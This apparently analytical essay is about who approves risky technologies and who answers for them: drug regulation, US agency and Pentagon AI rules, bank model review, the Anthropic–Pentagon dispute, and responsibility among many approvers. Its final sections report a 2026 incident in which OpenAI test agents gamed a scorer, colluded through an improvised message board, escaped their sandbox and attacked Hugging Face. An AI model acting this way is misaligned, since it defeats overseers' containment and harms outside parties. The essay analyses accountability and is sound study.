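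Under the US drug law of 1938, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only a handful in the United States, where the company had given out samples. Congress then changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

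The agency sometimes approves drugs that prove more dangerous than it thought. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the agency approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) turned out to have a serious new safety problem, but only three left the market for that reason. Most of the 71 were therefore not false approvals, since the drug was still worth having with a stronger warning. Problems were more common among drugs approved close to the review deadline, which suggests that hurrying reviewers makes their decisions less reliable.

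Wrongful refusals are harder to count. Sacks and colleagues examined 302 applications for new drugs in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (2014). The FDA approved half at the first attempt and another 71 later, after a median delay of 435 days. Patients who would have benefited from those 71 drugs typically waited more than a year longer for them. Some of the refusals were still correct at the time, because the company had chosen the wrong dose or hadn't yet produced convincing evidence.

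In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues tried to weigh the harm of approving drugs too slowly against the harm of approving unsafe ones. From 1992, fees from drug companies paid for more reviewers and faster decisions. The researchers estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew led to the loss of at most 56,000. On these figures, faster review saved at least two and a half times as many years of life as it lost. The comparison covers only faster licensing and doesn't show that patients would be better off with no licensing, which would give companies less reason to run careful trials.

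The right standard also varies with the disease. In the usual trial, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019) that the best chance to allow was about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. An AI regulator that applied one standard to every danger would make the same mistake. It should demand far more evidence about a model's ability to help make a pathogen than about its ability to write misleading advertisements, and it need not require a licence for most models.

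Withdrawing an approved drug can be slow when the company resists. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011, and a larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit. Agency staff proposed withdrawing it in October 2020, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on sale for two and a half years until the final decision in April 2023. A developer could sell several generations of models in that time, so an AI regulator with only the power to withdraw models would also need the power to suspend them during a dispute.

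Drug regulators have two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. A controlled trial measures a drug's effects on people like those who will take it, whereas nobody can run a trial of whether terrorists will misuse a model. Drugs also usually injure patients one at a time, so doctors can notice a pattern and stop prescribing them. With a model that could contribute to a pandemic, the first clear sign that approval was a mistake might be the pandemic itself. The risk of such a late warning strengthens the case for requiring permission in advance, but the regulator would have much poorer evidence than the FDA has and would probably make more errors, both in approving dangerous models and in blocking safe ones.

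A fixed deadline is still useful, because otherwise an agency can block a model indefinitely without ever refusing it. If the deadline passes, the release should remain on hold and the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision. This keeps an unexamined model off the market while still requiring the agency to give its reasons.

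## Approval by the organisation that uses the system

A model can pass its developer's tests and a government review and still be wrong for a particular job. A developer that releases a model accepts the risk from everything customers might do with it, while a hospital that uses the model to read patients' records accepts the risk of that one use. A release can endanger anyone a malicious buyer can reach, but the hospital's decision mostly affects its own patients. The hospital also needs different information to decide. The developer knows how it trained the model and what the tests found, whereas the hospital knows what its records look like, whether a nurse will check the output, and what could happen to a patient if nobody does.

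Suppose a model misreads one record in 1,000, and a hospital gives it 100,000 records a year. If the model drafts appointment letters and clerks catch 95% of the mistakes, five wrong letters go out. If it sets drug doses and nobody checks them, 100 patients get the wrong dose. The developer's tests would show the same error rate in both cases.

A local test can also contradict the developer's results. Epic, which sells health-record software, supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and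 found that it did so 63% of the time. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

### American federal agencies

Most American federal agencies follow the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued as memorandum M-25-21. Approval of a use involves these steps:

1. The agency decides whether the use is "high-impact". It is if the AI's output is a "principal basis", in the words quoted by the legal news site Mondaq, for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy, lists decisions about civil rights, health, housing, credit and employment among those covered.
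2. For a high-impact use, the agency tests the system before deployment and writes an impact assessment. This includes an independent review and a record of who accepts the risk.
3. The agency trains the operators, makes sure a person can intervene, monitors the system, and gives people a way to appeal.
4. If the use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must safely stop it unless its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver.
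5. To grant one, the officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must track waivers centrally, report them to OMB and release them publicly, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

By default, a system that fails the requirements has to stop, which is sensible. But the Chief AI Officer, who can grant a waiver, also has the job of promoting AI. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". OMB hears about each waiver, but its approval isn't required.

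A waiver leaves a public record, but an agency that classifies a use as less than high-impact doesn't need one. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits agency follow an AI recommendation in 97% of cases. The agency could argue that the use isn't high-impact because the caseworkers make the decisions and the recommendation is only one of several things they consider. The caseworkers would have formal authority over decisions that the software largely determines. OMB could make that argument harder to defend by asking agencies to report how often staff depart from the recommendation.

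### Autonomous weapons

M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive doesn't prohibit such weapons, but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't set a fixed level of judgment.

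Senior officials must approve a covered system twice, in addition to the normal weapons review. Before formal development, it needs the approval of the Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Before the armed forces field it, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, together with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. Each of these officials therefore has a veto. If machine learning or anything else later changes how the system operates, the system must be tested again.

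The three approvals are less independent than they look because a working group drawn from seven offices prepares the file for all the reviewers. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the group's job was to "put the paper package together". An error in that file could mislead all three reviewers.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls such exceptions significant loopholes. Waiving the review is worse in one respect than overruling the reviewers, because a Deputy Secretary who overrules them has heard their objections. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last.

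Little is known about how the procedure works in practice. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, in 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that did. The review therefore produced no approvals or refusals in its first seven years. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of these weapons until the end of 2029.

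### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long used statistical models to decide, for example, who gets a loan. From 2011, American supervisors expected banks to follow guidance called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default:

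1. The developers state the model's purpose, choose the data and test whether the model works as intended.
2. Validators examine the design and compare the predictions with actual defaults. They normally do this before the bank first uses the model.
3. The bank monitors the model in use, and looks again at its limitations if staff want to use it for something else, such as setting interest rates.
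4. Internal auditors check whether this process is rigorous, without repeating the validators' work.

The model should face "effective challenge" throughout, which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". This describes well what a reviewer needs, but it doesn't give the reviewer a veto. A bank can require the validators' approval before using a model, or it can let the head of lending overrule them.

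SR 26-2 also applies these principles to models that a bank buys, even if the supplier won't disclose its code or data. The bank should still learn how the model works and compare its results with real outcomes.

The guidance has three large gaps. Supervisors will not criticise a bank only for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank with an "urgent business need" may use a model before validation is complete, if it considers extra controls such as limits on use. The guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI, such as chatbots, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's conventional loan model may therefore get a more thorough review than an agent that moves customers' money. The accounting firm KPMG noted that the supervisors planned to ask for information about these newer systems.

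### How well users review AI in practice

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on whether users check what they buy. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their health records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. Richer hospitals and those that built their own models were more likely to check. The hospitals reported on themselves, so the true rates of checking may be lower. The four in ten that did not check accuracy could not have discovered a problem like the one in Michigan.

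A more thorough review can stop many projects. Stanford's hospital system assesses whether a proposed AI tool is fair, useful and reliable by examining its ethics, simulating its benefits, projecting its costs and planning how to monitor it. Alison Callahan and colleagues reported in *Standing on FURM Ground* (2024) that two of the first six tools had moved on to planning and implementation. The sample is very small, few hospitals have Stanford's resources, and the other four tools had not necessarily been refused.

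Finding a fault doesn't help if the reviewers can't make anyone act on it. In 2014, lawyers in Australia's Department of Social Services warned that it might be unlawful to calculate welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income across fortnights, as had been proposed. The government introduced the method anyway, in an automated scheme later known as Robodebt. According to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people. The lawyers were in the same position as an AI reviewer who can only advise, although the Robodebt software did simple arithmetic and was not AI.

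Waivers can also add up to a serious risk even if no single one looks alarming. If an agency grants ten waivers a year and each lasts four years, it will eventually have 40 in force. If each adds a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). An officer who considers waivers one at a time sees only the 1%. The Challenger launch followed a similar run of waivers. A central register is therefore useful mainly if someone is responsible for judging the total risk and can refuse a new waiver because of it.

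### Anthropic's refusal

In all three schemes the user makes the decision, but a supplier can limit it by refusing to sell for certain purposes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead.

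Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

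On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

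Most of the evidence suggests Anthropic had much less power than that. Its ban on the two uses was only a term in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery. The Pentagon also tested each new version before using it. The Pentagon could have broken the terms without Anthropic knowing, much as Microsoft ran its test in India without the joint safety board's approval.

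Hegseth's view has some support. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. A supplier that decides on exceptions during an operation has a veto over that operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

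### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, as the company's brief (Anthropic, 2026) explains, and the challenges went to different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
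| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The Californian court held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond beforehand. The court also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei in a message about a new contract that "we are very close here". The court emphasised that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, but its ruling also covered the orders to other agencies and to contractors, which went well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases.

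In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude. Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and a dispute over whether its terms covered an ongoing military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

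The two rulings are partly compatible, because a company can create a risk under the second law without being an adversary under the first. But the courts plainly disagree about why the government acted.

The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to many other companies. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, so if opacity were enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude every supplier of advanced AI. The majority relied on Anthropic's restrictions, which is a narrower ground but still affects any supplier that limits how customers use its product. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic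 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against the August ruling.

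### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

One argument for letting suppliers refuse is that they know their models' weaknesses better than the customer does. If Amodei was right that Claude could not reliably tell targets from bystanders, a general who relied on it would be accepting a risk without understanding it. The Pentagon's own testing weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it, since the hospital in Michigan also had to find out for itself that a product worked badly.

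Another argument is that the Pentagon can amend Directive 3000.09, which it wrote, or waive the directive's senior review, but it cannot change a contract without the supplier's agreement. The contract therefore gives some protection to people who have no part in the decision, such as civilians in a war zone or Americans under surveillance.

The first argument against a supplier veto is democratic. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither the public nor the armed forces chose Amodei. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank that supports the administration, argues that the August ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". An army may lose lives if it discovers during a battle that its software won't do something.

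If a supplier states its limits before the contract begins, the Pentagon can buy from somebody else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. If the supplier refuses during an operation, there may be no time to switch, since the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The worry about dependence is therefore a good reason to reject terms that require a telephone call for permission, or to keep a second supplier ready. It is a much weaker reason to punish a company for limits it disclosed from the start, and it does not support Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

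A refusal may also protect fewer people than its supporters hope, because another supplier may agree to do the job. If five suppliers could do it and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A refusal by the only company able to do the job would be far more effective, but also far more open to the objection that an unelected executive was setting military policy.

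A supplier should be free to refuse in advance, but the public shouldn't have to rely on that refusal. Congress could ban the two uses or regulate them more tightly. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then be subject to the same limits, whichever company supplied the model.

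## Who answers when many have approved

Before a hospital or a government department uses a model, the developer's testers, safety staff, executives and directors may all have approved it, as may an outside reviewer and the customer's own staff. If the model then injures someone, each can truthfully say that the others approved it too.

The injured person may still get compensation. Courts generally hold employers liable for harm that their staff cause at work, so a claimant doesn't have to identify the employee who made the mistake. But a payment by the company doesn't show who accepted the risk, and that person may accept the next one just as carelessly.

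### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to tell who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson preferred to judge each official by their own contribution and by what they knew. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that excuses everyone below, and he rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats an official who objected like one who pushed the plan through.

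Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, managers and others all contributed to the accidents. Nissenbaum also warned that people use the computer as a scapegoat, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

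In a problem of many hands, some people deserve blame but it is hard to find out who and how much, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody deserves it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we normally blame people only if they could foresee and control what happened, and that the makers and users of a machine that learns its own behaviour may be able to do neither. A developer has an obvious motive to describe an accident as a responsibility gap. But even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident, we can blame anyone who chose to run the system knowing that its behaviour was unpredictable.

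Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In her 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones", Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for people who are blamed for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish describes how the nearest human operator can similarly take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

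In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer drove, and had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the car's only operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had not been watching the road and could probably have braked in time, so she deserved some of the blame, but she had no say in Uber's decisions about the safeguards.

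### How responsible each approver is

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure a person's part in a joint decision. An approver's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other people's votes that would have to change to make the approver's vote decisive, so that the outcome would flip if the approver switched. Someone whose vote did nothing to bring about the outcome has a degree of 0.

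Suppose three reviewers all approve an unsafe release. If the rules required all three approvals, any reviewer could have stopped it alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If two approvals were enough, one colleague would have had to switch before a reviewer's vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/2. If one was enough, two colleagues would have had to switch, so each has a degree of 1/3.

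These figures add up to 3 under unanimity, so they aren't shares of a fixed total. They give some support to Sahoo and colleagues' assumption that a veto restores full responsibility, because anyone who approved a release they could have vetoed has a degree of responsibility of 1. On this measure, adding approvers doesn't dilute responsibility as long as the rules require every approval.

The difficulty is that the degree of 1 applies after everybody has approved. A reviewer who is deciding whether to sign doesn't know what the others will do. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that the person thought possible beforehand. Suppose a reviewer who approves an unsafe system believes that each of two colleagues has an independent 20% chance of passing it:

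| Approvals required | Responsibility if all three approved | Expected responsibility when signing |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 0.04 |
| Two of three | 1/2 | 0.34 |
| Any one | 1/3 | 0.81 |

If all three reviewers must approve, one reviewer's mistake leads to a release only if both colleagues also make it, which happens 4% of the time. If two approvals are enough, there is a 32% chance that exactly one colleague also approves, which gives the reviewer a degree of responsibility of 1, and a 4% chance that both do, which gives 1/2. The reviewer's average degree of responsibility is then 0.34, counting cases with no release as 0.

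Requiring everyone's approval thus makes each approver more responsible after an accident but less worried about one beforehand. Approvers worry less because they trust their colleagues to check. A reviewer who knows that the other two sign everything has an expected degree of responsibility of 1 under unanimity, and should check as carefully as if working alone.

The measure counts only causes, so a junior employee who signs under threat of dismissal can have the same degree as the executive who made the threat. The measure also applies to people without a vote. If a tester gives all three reviewers a misleading report, and they would have refused after an honest one, the tester's degree is 1 under any of the three rules.

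### Experiments on shared decisions

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave worse when they share a decision, even if any one of them can prevent the bad outcome. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, people could either split money equally with a stranger, at $5 each, or take $6 and leave the stranger $1. Of those who decided alone, 26% chose the unequal split. In another version, two people decided for one stranger, and either could veto the unequal split because it took effect only if both chose it. Still, 65% chose it.

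If the two people in a pair each chose independently at that 65% rate, the stranger would get the worse deal 42% of the time (0.65²), compared with 26% when one person decided, so adding a second veto would have made the bad outcome more likely. The groups had only about 20 deciders each, so the true rate could easily be well above or below 65%, and a choice about a few dollars is a poor substitute for a decision about a dangerous release. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people's standards stay the same when a company adds another approval.

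Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied the opposite rule, under which any one person could cause the harm, in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Participants could take €10 and let a laboratory mouse be killed, or give up the money and save the mouse. About 46% took the money when they decided alone. In groups of eight, all eight mice died if at least one member took the money, and about 59% of members took it. If the other seven members had chosen as people did alone, all seven would have refused only about 1.3% of the time (0.54⁷), so one member's refusal would almost never have saved the mice. Falk and colleagues found that participants' beliefs about whether their choice would matter largely explained why people took the money more often in groups.

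In the experiment where everyone had to agree to the harm, participants could excuse their own agreement by hoping that somebody else would refuse. A safety officer on a release committee that requires unanimity has the same temptation. In the other experiment, one person was enough to cause the harm, so participants could expect that somebody else would do it anyway, an excuse that also tempts a developer with a careless rival.

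Passing a decision to somebody else can also shift the blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people in groups of four. One member, the decider, could give everyone 5 points, or take 9 points, give 9 to a second member and leave the other two with 1 each. The decider could instead hand the choice to the second member. One of the two who stood to lose could then pay to take points away from the rest. When the delegate chose the unfair split, the delegate received most of the punishment, although the decider had gained just as much. Deciders also delegated more often when they could be punished.

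If outsiders react as these participants did, a delegate who approves a release on behalf of OpenAI's chief executive will take most of the blame for a bad decision. The company could reduce this problem by stating in advance that the chief executive still answers for choosing the delegate and for any pressure on them.

The order of signatures may matter too. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (2015), Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy had people vote one after another. Those who lost money punished the voter who cast the deciding vote more than others who had voted the same way, and some voters seemed to avoid casting it. If a company collects signatures in sequence, its staff may compete to sign early.

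### Directors' and officers' duty of oversight

Many large American companies, including OpenAI's, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee the business. The rule comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and recognised two ways to break it:

- The directors utterly fail to set up any system for reporting or controlling risks.
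- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so prevent themselves from learning of problems that need their attention.

Either way, the claimant must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

Courts have been more willing to let such claims proceed when the risk is central to the company's business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food-safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report on food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue, holding that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee a risk that is "mission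 critical".

The Court of Chancery applied this to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The court allowed the claim to proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. The victims' families had to make their own claims.

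In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the same court held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. An officer must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the area they manage and report serious warnings upwards. The court later dismissed the claims against the company's directors because they had responded once they learned of the problem.

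For an AI developer, safety is plausibly mission critical, so a board with no means of hearing about dangerous tests would be taking a legal risk. A board with a safety committee is in a much stronger legal position, even if the committee works badly. Shareholders also sued the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to reach many of its customers. The Court of Chancery dismissed that case in 2022, noting that the directors had not knowingly let the company break the law. More laws now apply to AI developers, such as California's SB 53, so directors who knowingly let management ignore the company's published safety framework would be easier to sue than SolarWinds' directors were.

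Because a case against directors must prove what they knew, a director who never hears of a warning can hardly be shown to have consciously ignored it. The law counters this by requiring some reporting system, but it does little to ensure that the system works.

### Making someone answerable

One remedy is to have one named person accept the risk before release, as the American military does, so that nobody has to work out afterwards who was in charge. British regulators have applied a similar idea to banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

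Recording dissent helps distinguish reviewers whom a joint approval would treat alike. If two of three approvals are required and all three reviewers approve, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If one dissents, the dissenter's degree falls to 0 and the other two reviewers' degrees rise to 1. Delaware law uses such records in one narrow area, unlawful dividends. Directors who wilfully or negligently approve an unlawful dividend are jointly liable, but a director who dissented can escape liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes.

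People may record a dissent to protect themselves and do nothing else. A company can discourage this by requiring dissenters to describe the evidence behind their objection and what would change their minds. It could also send the dissent to the next level of management, as NASA does.

Written reasons are most useful when an executive overrides a reviewer, because the executive has to explain what is wrong with the objection. Company lawyers may advise executives to write as little as possible, since a court might later read what they wrote. Legislators could counter that advice by letting a court presume that an executive who gave no reasons had none.

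Joint liability lets an injured person collect the full sum from any of those responsible, who can then seek contributions from the others. This protects the victim if one of them is bankrupt, but it may not make the approvers more careful. Suppose a check would take a reviewer 40 units of effort and prevent an expected loss of 90 units. Three reviewers who each expect to pay a third of the loss would save only 30 by checking, so none of them will. If the company assigns the check to one reviewer and holds that reviewer liable for the whole loss, the reviewer will do it.

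Joint liability suits companies better than individuals, because companies such as a developer and a hospital can both insure themselves and argue afterwards about their shares of the liability. Inside a company, naming the person who accepts the risk and keeping a record of dissents and reasons would do more to change behaviour than joint liability.

### Whether the signatory becomes a scapegoat

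A company that needs only one signature can deliberately create a moral crumple zone by choosing somebody expendable to sign. If the product lead signs under pressure and the release goes wrong, the company can dismiss the product lead and change nothing else.

A case under the British rules shows the difficulty. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances without properly checking that the supplier was ready. TSB's board had also approved the move. Abarca was fined for a failure in his own job, so he wasn't simply a scapegoat, but a customer might reasonably wonder why no other individual was fined.

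The objection is a good reason to restrict who may sign. The signatory should be able to refuse without losing their job, see the original test results, and delay the release to get more evidence. If a person can't do all three, someone more senior who can should sign instead. One person's signature also shouldn't excuse anyone else. The testers still answer for the honesty of their report, and an executive who threatened the signatory answers for the threat.

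Punishing a signatory for every bad outcome would make signatories too cautious. Someone who gains 1 unit from a successful release and loses 100 from a failed one has reason to refuse whenever the chance of failure is above about 1%, even if the public would accept a 5% chance for the benefits. The British test of reasonable steps is better because a manager who checked properly but was unlucky is not liable.

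### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 happened during testing rather than after a release. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI explains in its technical report of August 2026 that it had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. It had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Its staff thus authorised a test of models with reduced safeguards, but nobody is known to have authorised an attack on another company.

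OpenAI had warnings before July. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory, a service for storing software packages, as a message board and a route into the network.

After Artifactory failed on 4 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again. They then exploited a weakness in Artifactory unknown to OpenAI, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July.

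Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the main message board during the attack, and about 700 joined the attack. Most had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

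Wijk and colleagues provide good evidence of what the agents did, but little about the people who let the tests run. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they reported no undisclosed redaction that mattered to their conclusions. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.

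OpenAI's report describes those people mostly by function or not at all:

| Decision | Date | Who made it, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests with some safeguards off | Before the attack | Not stated |
| Let the run continue after the alert | 27 June | On-call response staff advised that it need not stop |
| Resume cyber tests after the compromise | 7 July | Not stated |
| Stop all training and use of the research model | 25 July | "OpenAI" |

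The 7 July decision matters most by Chockler and Halpern's measure. The attack came from runs that began after the restart, so if one person alone could have kept the tests off, that person's degree of responsibility is 1. Stopping the run on 27 June might also have prevented the attack, but OpenAI could have started another run a few days later. Yet the on-call staff are the only people whose advice to continue appears in the report, so they are the most likely to take the blame, as a crumple zone.

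### Many hands or a responsibility gap

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That description makes the break-in sound like a responsibility gap. But OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Probably nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. But by 5 July, responders had evidence of an administrator-level takeover of a service that the agents used. It was then fairly easy to foresee that agents might escape through some other weakness, even though OpenAI had closed the known ones. This weakens the case for a gap, at least for the restart.

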